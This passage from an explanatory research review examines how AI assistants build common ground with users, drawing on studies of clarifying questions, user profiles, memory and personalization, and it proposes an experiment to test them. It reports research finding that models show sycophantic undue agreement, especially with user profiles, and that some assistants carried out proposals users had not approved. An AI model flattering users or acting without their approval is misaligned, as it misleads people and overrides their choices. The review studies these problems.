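The functional version of the grounding criterion suggests looking instead at how the model's behavior changes with what its partner means and understands. A model acting as the worker should ask which tile the helper means if two fit the description, and proceed if only one does. Its names for the tiles should get shorter once a partner has accepted them, without a loss of accuracy, and longer again for a new partner who wasn't there, as in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's study.

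A correction should also have a lasting effect. In one puzzle, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a tile by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same tile without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the instruction. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting an earlier repair. But the pattern had changed, so the two had not really settled how the tile should lie. A partner keeping track of the conversation might have asked whether to rotate the tile again.

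### Training for more than the next reply

If judging one reply at a time discourages questions, developers can instead reward a model for how the conversation turns out. CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, does this by simulating how a conversation might continue after a reply and rewarding replies that help later on. A clarifying question can therefore be rewarded for the better draft it leads to. Poelitz and colleagues cite CollabLLM as evidence that people and models collaborate better when the model does more to build common ground.

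Training can also teach a model to refer to things more briefly as a conversation goes on. According to Zeng and colleagues, models that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained this way shortened their messages by up to 26% in a reference game and were better than versions without this training at answering questions about documents over several turns. In an earlier study by Tang and colleagues (2024), an open model described and identified objects better after training on whether its messages had succeeded, but it did not reach the human level.

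These results make it unlikely that language models are incapable of grounding. But a model will learn to ask too many questions if the simulated user answers them all patiently and the reward doesn't account for the time this takes. The reward has to reflect Maya's 20 seconds if the assistant is to consider them later.

### What OpenAI tells its models about asking

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on October 29, 2026, and says that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want.

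The Spec describes a goal and does not measure how often models ask. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarizes the guidance on unclear requests. A model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and cover all the likely readings of an ambiguous one if it can. It should check with the user if it expects she might not endorse her request on reflection, or if there is a new opportunity she might want. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. On this summary, the model has to judge when a question is worth asking, much as it does on the intermediate view.

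When drafting, an assistant can cover several interpretations of a request. It could send Maya one report with the spelling corrected and another at half the length, though she might have preferred a question to a second document. If it is unclear whether the suppliers should see the prices, the assistant cannot cover both interpretations when it emails them the report, because the email must either include the prices or leave them out.

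The Spec also says that a model may help people reflect, but warns it not to treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as "a decision the user has already made". Many assistants in Chen and colleagues' benchmark went against this advice by carrying out a proposal merely because the user seemed likely to approve.

The advice on history is more mixed. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. This fits the intermediate view. But the model should also work the information in "silently or naturally" when it can, which makes replies smoother but hides the assistant's assumptions from the user.

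## Feeling understood and being understood

When an assistant uses what it knows about Maya without telling her, she can judge whether it understands her mainly by whether its answers seem to suit her. That impression can mislead her, since an answer may seem to suit her because it describes her in terms that fit almost anybody or agrees with her when she is wrong. A clarifying question can mislead her too, even though such questions are the usual way to clear up misunderstandings.

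### Clarifying questions and planted mistakes

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Each person worked through three of six scenarios, such as buying a smart lock or arranging a group dinner. A brief listed the requirements, including installation within a week for the lock, and stayed on the screen while they read the answer.

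Half the participants got an answer straight away. The other half first replied to two questions about preferences that the brief left open, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves or have somebody do it. Each answer dealt with three parts of the decision, two of which the questions had covered.

Each participant got three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. A faulty answer might recommend a lock that the participant could install herself, as she wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could use each answer unchanged, or mark the parts they wanted changed and write a request.

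| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the mistake in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% (not significant) |
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

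People accepted more answers after questions, both correct and faulty. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty answers hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so people did not get worse at telling them apart.

Most of the extra acceptance of faulty answers involved mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of those answers, compared with 43% when the mistake lay elsewhere, which is close to the 39% in the group without questions. They also named the mistake less often in the parts the questions had covered (23%, compared with 37%). Someone who has just told the assistant who will install the lock may feel that installation is settled, even though the question had nothing to do with the deadline.

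General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people felt the assistant was handling this particular task well, without coming to think more highly of it in general.

Participants rarely objected when they only suspected a mistake. After the study, the researchers pointed out each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. When participants said they had only suspected a problem, they had kept the faulty paragraph 90% of the time.

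### Better answers or less checking

These results are harder to interpret because the questions also improved the answers. In the question group, two of the three parts followed the person's own choices, while in the other group the researchers chose every part at random. Someone who wanted an installer but got a lock he had to install himself had a good reason to ask for a change, whether or not he noticed the delivery date.

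In the group without questions, people responded to 18% of faulty answers with a written request about preferences, compared with 11% in the group with questions. Requests that named the mistake fell by about as much. So part of the difference between 39% and 52% probably reflects people who got what they wanted rather than people who stopped checking.

The comparison within the question group has the same weakness, because the parts the assistant asked about were also the parts that followed people's choices. A good fit doesn't hide a two-week delivery, but people may have taken it as a reason not to look for one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of getting an answer that fits. It would have helped to include a third group whose assistant had an accurate profile of their preferences and could have given equally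 fitting answers without asking.

The shorter reading times are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem, because people who have just weighed two options can read about them faster. Also, nobody had to live with the lock, and people may check more carefully when a mistake would affect them.

### What this means for the case against profiles

The critic of profiles wants users to have evidence of how the assistant understood their words. People in this experiment had such evidence, because the assistant asked about a preference and the paragraph they then read showed that it had understood their answer. This was good evidence about the preference, but people seem to have treated it as evidence about the deadline too. An exchange can therefore create false confidence, just as a profile can.

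The critic can still point out that Zheng and colleagues' participants had the requirements in front of them and could have found every mistake, while Maya cannot inspect an assumption that comes from a profile she has never seen. But on the functional version of the grounding criterion, the user has to object to a misreading as well as be able to notice it, and a question may make her less likely to object.

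This adds a cost to the earlier calculation of when to ask. Suppose that one answer in ten contains some other mistake, which wastes ten minutes if Maya lets it through. If a question leads her to let through 13 more of every 100 such mistakes, as the raw difference suggests, it costs her

0.13 × 0.1 × 600 ≈ 8 seconds

per request. In the earlier example, with ten minutes at stake, a question saved her 28 seconds when the assistant was 90% sure, so it would still be worth asking. When the assistant was 97% sure, going ahead was better by 5.6 seconds, and the extra cost raises that to about 13. The true cost is probably lower, because some of those 13 people were content with an answer that suited them better.

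An assistant could reduce this burden by saying what it and the user have and haven't settled. Zheng and colleagues propose showing users which parts of an answer follow their preferences and which requirements the system has checked. For Maya's report, the assistant might write, "I've taken the prices out, as you asked, but I haven't checked that the totals still add up."

### A sketch that fits everybody

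People can also feel that somebody knows them without any relevant exchange. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving a personality test to 39 of his students. He later gave each of them a sketch supposedly based on the results, and they rated how well it described them, averaging about 4.3 out of 5. Every student had received the same sketch, which Forer had put together largely from an astrology book.

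Many of the statements may well have been true of the students who accepted them. Most people would agree, for instance, that they want others to like them. But the students wrongly thought that their test results described them in particular. An assistant could make the same impression on Maya by writing, "I know you care about getting the details right." She would probably agree, and so would almost anyone else who sends reports to suppliers.

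Something similar may have happened in the marketing experiment. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, asked participants whether the assistant seemed tailored to their preferences. 72.4% of those who had the generic assistant said it did, but a model that compared its replies with their profiles found signs of personalization in only 7.6% of the replies.

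These people may have been right. The generic assistant could adapt to what they wrote during the conversation, and the comparison with their profiles would miss that adaptation. They had also just completed a series of tests and an interview, so they had some reason to expect a personalized assistant.

This explanation works less well for the rise to about 90% among people whose assistant had a profile, because the figure reached that level whether the profile was their own or a stranger's. A company that surveyed its users would therefore get much the same answer even if it had mixed up all their profiles.

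### Matching the user's personality or opinions

Some designers hope to use a trait profile to give the assistant a personality that suits the user. People tend to like others who resemble them, so an obvious approach is to give introverts an introverted assistant. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Bytes of a Feather*, tested this with 1,000 people in the UK, who each spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich with an assistant that ran on a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant an introverted or extraverted manner and a position for or against. Because it had no profile of the person, any match between them was due to chance.

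Matching the assistant's personality to the user's did not help. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted assistant about equally, and introverts rated the introverted assistant as less competent and trustworthy than extraverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it tiring to keep a conversation going with a hesitant partner.

People rated the assistant as more competent, warm and trustworthy when it happened to share their view. They also found it more persuasive, yet they changed their views more after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them. This is partly unavoidable, since people who already agree have less room to change their views, but it shows how much users' impressions of a conversation can differ from its effects.

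Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, reached a more favorable conclusion about personality. They had 150 people plan a trip with an assistant that expressed all the Big Five traits weakly, moderately or strongly. People gave better ratings when the assistant's traits were closer to their own. However, the moderate assistant also got the best ratings overall, and it was probably closer to most people than either extreme, so some of the apparent benefit of matching may have come from moderation.

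*Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found that students with an analytical personality type preferred GPT-4 and those with an idealistic type preferred Claude 3.5. Only four students of each type used each model, and the researchers did not adapt either model to anyone.

All three studies measured how people rated an assistant, and none tested whether it had understood what they asked for. On this evidence, an assistant that agrees with the user's opinion gets good ratings more reliably than one that matches her personality. This is concerning if a profile tells the assistant what she thinks.

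### Profiles and undue agreement

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user more than it should. Suppose Maya wrongly believes that the suppliers have already seen one another's prices. She tells the assistant this, and it replies, "Then it's fine to leave them in." She will probably feel that it followed her reasoning. But if it would have agreed with anything she said, it could have given the same reply without understanding her, so its agreement is no evidence that it understood.

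Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether a user profile increases undue agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw undue agreement from a model talking to a particular invented person. When they put a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message, undue agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

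A stranger's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the details about this user and not merely to the presence of a profile. The effect was also smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, so a test that places the profile right before the question may overstate the problem in long chats.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used data from 38 real students. They asked a chatbot their ordinary questions for two weeks, and a model condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict from a Reddit forum. In each case, forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the writer had done anything wrong.

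| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's conversations (points) | Change with the memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues point out that this may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that developers can avoid the problem, at least in stories like these.

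Condensing a conversation can also remove corrections of the user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and passed them to three memory systems. They later asked a model a related multiple-choice question and measured how often it switched from a correct answer to the one the user's belief favored. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with only what Mem0 had stored. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

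The moral questions may exaggerate the danger, since a model could reasonably assume that the user wants answers based on their stored moral views. But the rate on these questions was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's view (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user had then admitted the mistake. Mem0 evidently kept the user's claim without the assistant's reply, whereas Chen and colleagues found memory systems that stored the assistant's proposal without the user's reply. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by including the assistant's turns in what the system processed.

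These profiles and memories mostly recorded what users had said or believed. A trait profile like Maya's may have a different effect. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of invented users covering their age, education, intelligence and Big Five traits. A judging model then compared each reply with one written without the description, so 50% would mean no difference.

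For stories from the same Reddit forum, the judge found the personalized reply more emotionally supportive in 64% of pairs and more hesitant or deferential in 68%. It found no consistent difference in how the replies assigned blame. On other requests for advice, the personalized replies were less likely to accept the user's view of the problem. The descriptions also did not systematically make the models agree with factual errors.

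In debates, however, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs. In the one model that the researchers tested separately, details such as the user's age and education were enough to produce this effect. So a trait profile may not lead an assistant to endorse Maya's mistake about the prices, but it can make the reply sound more understanding. Kelley and Riedl note that people may take such warmth for agreement.

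Two broader tests also found more undue agreement when models had information about the user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found it across 13 models, with both profiles and retrieved memories. In *PersistBench*, the median model failed on about 97% of the cases that tested for undue agreement. The researchers searched for cases that would trigger the problem and counted a failure if any one of three replies was bad, so that figure does not show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

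The same benchmark shows why an assistant cannot just ignore most of its memories. When the researchers gave the models only memories that closely resembled the question, the average failure rate for undue agreement fell from 88% to 14%. But in cases where a memory would have helped, the failure rate rose from 20% to 97%.

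## Experiments that could tell substitution from imitation

A profile could improve an assistant's work through substitution or imitation. It substitutes if it tells the assistant enough about Maya to replace some of the evidence the two would otherwise exchange, leaving them less to check. Imitation would mean that the profile merely makes the assistant act like a partner who has understood her, for instance by starting work sooner or sounding more certain. A stranger's profile might have that effect just as well.

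The experiments described so far cannot separate substitution from imitation, because each varied either what one party knew about the other or how they could check their understanding, but not both. But some researchers have swapped one user's profile for another's, and their results show what a better experiment would need.

### What happens when researchers swap profiles

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a small language model sort news articles into 15 categories, giving it up to six earlier articles from the user's history.

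| History the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A mixture of other users' articles in the same categories | 78.4% |
| None, with a model trained to work without one | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, with a model trained to expect one | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The user's own history beat a random user's by 10.1 points, but that gap does not measure personal knowledge alone. The random user's history covered different subjects, and it left the model 7.9 points below one trained to work without any history. A mixture of other people's articles on the same subjects came within about a point of the user's own history. For users who were not in the training data, their own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, and the true difference could be zero.

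A crude score can also hide personal knowledge. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) swapped whole profiles across six tasks, and quality fell only from 100 to 98 on its index. The study also measured how much a profile raised the probability that the model gave to the reference answer. By that measure, the swap removed nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. *PRIME* (2025) replaced a user's written profile and a set of model weights trained on that user with somebody else's, and every measure got worse.

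Two persuasion studies have tested wrong profiles on people. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages. The messages moved readers by an average of 4.8 points when GPT-4 had their real attributes, 3.1 when it had wrong ones and 6.2 when it had none. Only the difference between wrong attributes and none was significant. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, had people divide a ten-cent bonus among charities after reading their appeals. In the first of two experiments, personalized appeals did no better than generic ones. In the second, people gave 13.7% of the bonus to a charity whose appeal was written for somebody like them, 11.1% to one with a generic appeal and 11.0% to one whose appeal was written for somebody of the opposite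 gender, politics and religiosity.

An opposite profile is a harsher test than a stranger's because it is deliberately wrong. Persuasion also has no correct outcome, and the readers in these studies could not reply.

### Profiles and questions on the same tasks

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying both. They built simulated users from profiles of 37 attributes and had each one phrase web tasks, such as booking a stay, in its own words. GPT-6 Astra then attempted the tasks and could ask up to five questions. Giving it the user's profile lowered completion by 2.7 points on tasks that involved finding information and raised it by 2.8 points on tasks that involved taking action, though the rise was not significant. When the researchers instead required it to ask at least one question, completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

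Neither change helped, but the researchers tried them separately and never blocked questions, so the results cannot show whether one replaces the other. The questions may also have been poor. Across the nine models in the main experiment, only 24% of questions concerned something the user had left out.

The checker scored success against the original task, not against what the user had asked for. In 11.2% of the cases where a user's version scored below the original, the user had asked the assistant to stop early, for instance to review a draft, and the checker counted this as a failure. The users' own judgments were also unreliable. They considered 56% of failed action tasks done when the assistant delivered its work, but only 27% once they saw what had changed on the website.

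Poelitz and colleagues restricted feedback without using profiles in their puzzle task, as did Jones and colleagues in their Tangram game. According to *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), participants in the Tangram game did not know whether their partner was a person or GPT-5, and those paired with GPT-5 waited a random length of time, as if being matched with a person. This keeps people's expectations about AI from affecting the result.

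### A design that varies both

The following experiment is this reference's own proposal, and the results in its examples are invented. The assistant has the user's profile, a random stranger's profile or no profile. In each of these conditions, the researchers allow checking for half the users, who can exchange messages with the assistant before it delivers its work. They block checking for the other half, so each user sends one request and the assistant delivers one result without asking anything or announcing its plans. All three arms of Kelley and colleagues' study allowed checking, while Clark and Krych blocked it between people by using taped instructions.

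The stranger's profile controls for the presence of any text about a person, as a similar baseline does in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026). The assistant without a profile needs instructions written for working without one, because Romanova and colleagues' model did worse without a history if it had been trained to expect one.

Users write their requests before they learn whether they can check, because those who knew they could not might write more carefully. When checking is blocked, the user has no further part in producing the result, so the researchers can also rerun the same request with different profiles. One rerun should use the profile of somebody in the same job. If that profile produces a better result than a random stranger's, knowledge of the profession is helping, and any further advantage of the user's own profile comes from knowledge of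 the individual.

Two more cells test the objection that only the assistant has the profile. Users first read their profiles and learn that the assistant has them, and the assistant is told that they know. Only half of the users can check. A distantly related study suggests that telling people about the profile may change little by itself. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) used popups to warn people about political ads tailored to their personality, and the tailored ads still had an advantage. But a warning does not show people what their profile contains.

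### Requests with a known right outcome

Suppose Maya sees a messy supplier report and six finished versions of it. One has only the spelling corrected, another is half as long, and a third has no prices. She privately picks the version she would want, then asks the assistant for it in her own words. Software can check whether the result has that version's features. Maya has to choose the version herself because her profile could not predict one that researchers assigned at random.

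To test the answer side, the experimenter first gives the user a short test of what she already knows. The assistant then explains something she needs to know, such as how a volume discount works. If checking is blocked, she cannot ask about the explanation. With the explanation hidden, she restates it and calculates the price of a new order. The calculation is included because a profile helped Nückles and colleagues' tutors teach students to apply theories but did not help them teach definitions.

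Researchers should report results for requests and answers separately, and test trait profiles separately from knowledge profiles. An average across these could hide that a knowledge profile improves explanations while a trait score has no effect.

### Whether each side knows what the other understood

To measure mutual belief, the researchers ask each party to predict what the other has understood. Maya marks the version she expects to receive before she sees the result. The assistant names the version it thinks she wants and the one it thinks she expects. If all three answers match her private choice, Maya and the assistant have at least the first levels of mutual belief.

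On the answer side, the assistant estimates the probability that she will price the new order correctly, and she predicts what it will say. A standard way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An assistant that gives her a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if she succeeds and 0.81 if she fails.

These answers can agree by chance. If most people want only the spelling corrected and everybody expects this, all three answers will often match without any communication. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by pairing Maya's answers with those of an assistant that worked with another user. The questions might also make people think harder, so only a random half of users should get them. Researchers can ask a copy of the assistant its questions, which leaves the real conversation unchanged.

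The researchers measure effort as the total time and words both parties use, and should also report each party's share. A blocked exchange is short by design, so for a fair comparison they record the first result, then let both parties continue until Maya has the report she wanted, and count all the effort up to that point.

### How much checking a profile replaces

If a profile substitutes for checking, then checking should add less when the assistant has one. A simple measure of substitution is

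S = 1 − (gain from checking with the user's own profile ÷ gain from checking with no profile).

S is 0 if checking helps just as much with the profile, and 1 if it no longer helps at all. Suppose the experiment gives these success rates:

| Profile | Checking blocked | Checking allowed | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| The user's own | 80% | 87% | 7 points |
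| A stranger's | 78% | 86% | 8 points |

The user's own profile seems to replace 72% of the benefit of checking (S = 1 − 7/25 = 0.72), and a stranger's profile seems to replace 68%. With checking blocked, a stranger's profile would also give a user 18 of the 20 points that she gains from her own. Most of the apparent benefit therefore does not come from knowledge of this user. Perhaps any profile reminds the assistant that it is working for a professional, in which case one sentence in everybody's instructions would work as well.

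S means little without the success rates behind it, because it can also be high when a profile has only made checking less useful. If a profile left success with checking blocked at 60%, and allowing checking raised it to just 67%, S would again be 0.72.

Even a real reduction in S's second term can have two causes. The profile may leave fewer mistakes to fix, and checking may fix a smaller share of them. Without a profile, checking fixed 25 of every 40 mistakes. If it still fixed that share of the 20 that remain with a profile, success would reach 92.5% and S would be 0.5. S is 0.72, so checking also fixed a smaller share, either because the remaining mistakes were subtler or because the assistant asked less.

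Ceiling effects can also inflate S. If the task is so easy that almost everyone succeeds after checking, the gain with a profile must be small. Using log-odds, which stretch the scale near 100%, lowers S in the example to 0.61. The tasks should be hard enough that some users fail even with a profile and free checking.

### When the user wants something unexpected

An average success rate can hide poor results for people whose profile is misleading. Suppose the profile correctly predicts five requests in six. If the assistant succeeds on 90% of those and 30% of the others, its average success rate is 80%, the same as in the example.

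Before the experiment, a model should therefore predict from each profile which version the user will pick. Requests where the user picks something else are against-profile trials. These may be rare, so the researchers can create more, for example by telling some users that their manager needs a single page. Each against-profile trial is paired with one in which the user wants what the profile predicts. As with Chen and colleagues' matched histories, the assistant gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

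These trials can also show whether the assistant learns from a correction. Maya tells it, "One page when it's for my manager," and the next day asks for two documents, one for her manager and one for her own files. The correction should affect only the one for her manager. Some existing tests cover parts of this. *Memadapter* (2026) scores whether an answer follows a newer preference instead of an outdated one, and *MemConflict* (2026) gives invented users preferences that depend on conditions.

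An experiment should count each type of error separately. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes acting on an outdated preference, relying on an assumption without saying so, and asking about something the user has already answered. Without a penalty for needless questions, an assistant could score well by asking Maya about everything.

### What each view predicts

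In the table, "predictions" means how well each party predicts what the other has understood.

| Profile and exchange | A profile supplies common ground | Common ground needs evidence from both sides | A profile reduces the evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, blocked | Low success, poor predictions | Low success, poor predictions | Low success, poor predictions |
| None, allowed | High success, good predictions, much effort | High success, good predictions | High success after many checks |
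| Own, blocked | Success and predictions nearly as good as with checking | Success may rise, but predictions stay poor | Success rises as far as the profile is accurate |
| Own, allowed | Little further gain | Predictions improve about as much as without a profile | A smaller gain than without a profile, from fewer checks |
| Stranger's, blocked | No better than no profile | No better than no profile, poor predictions | Worse than no profile if the assistant trusts it |
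| Stranger's, allowed | Worse than with the user's own | As good as no profile, after more repairs | Close to no profile, after more checks |
| Own and visible, blocked | The best result without checking | Users predict the assistant's habits, but not its reading of this request | Similar to the hidden profile, with fewer surprises |
| Own and visible, allowed | Little further gain | The best predictions | The fewest wrong assumptions left uncorrected |

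The condition with the user's own profile and blocked checking separates the views best. Good predictions there would refute the critic, because the two parties would have mutual belief about a request without exchanging any evidence about it. High success alone would not refute the critic, who accepts that a profile can help an assistant guess. If predictions stayed poor even when users could see their profiles, that would count against the defender of profiles. The intermediate view would fail if accurate profiles raised success without making checking any less helpful.

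If profiles only imitate understanding, a user's own profile and a stranger's will give similar results in every condition. Results in the against-profile trials would be no worse with the user's own profile than with a stranger's, because the assistant would not be using the profile's contents.

### Simulated users, model graders and sample size

Simulated users would make these experiments much cheaper, but a user simulated from a profile has the preferences that the profile predicts. The user's own profile would then work far better than it would for a real person, and an unexpected preference might never come up. Li and colleagues also cite work by Zhou and colleagues, who replaced a benchmark's simulated customers with 451 people. The simulated customers were more polite and gave more complete information at the start, which leaves an assistant less to find out by asking questions.

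Model graders are risky for similar reasons. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri et al., 2026) tested whether people and models could recognize answers that failed to use relevant information about a user. People recognized 94.4% of them, and the best model recognized 63.9%. Models often judged instead that the answer had used information it should have ignored. Software can check Maya's report and her calculation, but people who don't know which cell she was in should grade her restatement.

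With 400 independent participants per cell and success near 80%, each success rate has a standard error of 2 points:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02.

The test for substitution compares two gains, so it uses four cells, which doubles the standard error to about 4 points. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 11 points. The 18-point difference between the gains in the example is large enough, but S would still be uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.50 to 0.94.

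The eight cells would need 3,200 people, and several requests from the same person are not independent participants. Even this would be far too few to confirm the two-point advantage of a user's own profile over a stranger's, which would take about 6,500 people in each of the two cells. Running the same blocked requests with both profiles would make the comparison more precise. If the two runs differed in success on only 10% of requests, the standard error with 400 users would fall from 2.9 points to 1.6. A two-point advantage would still be hard to detect, but the experiment could rule out a large one.
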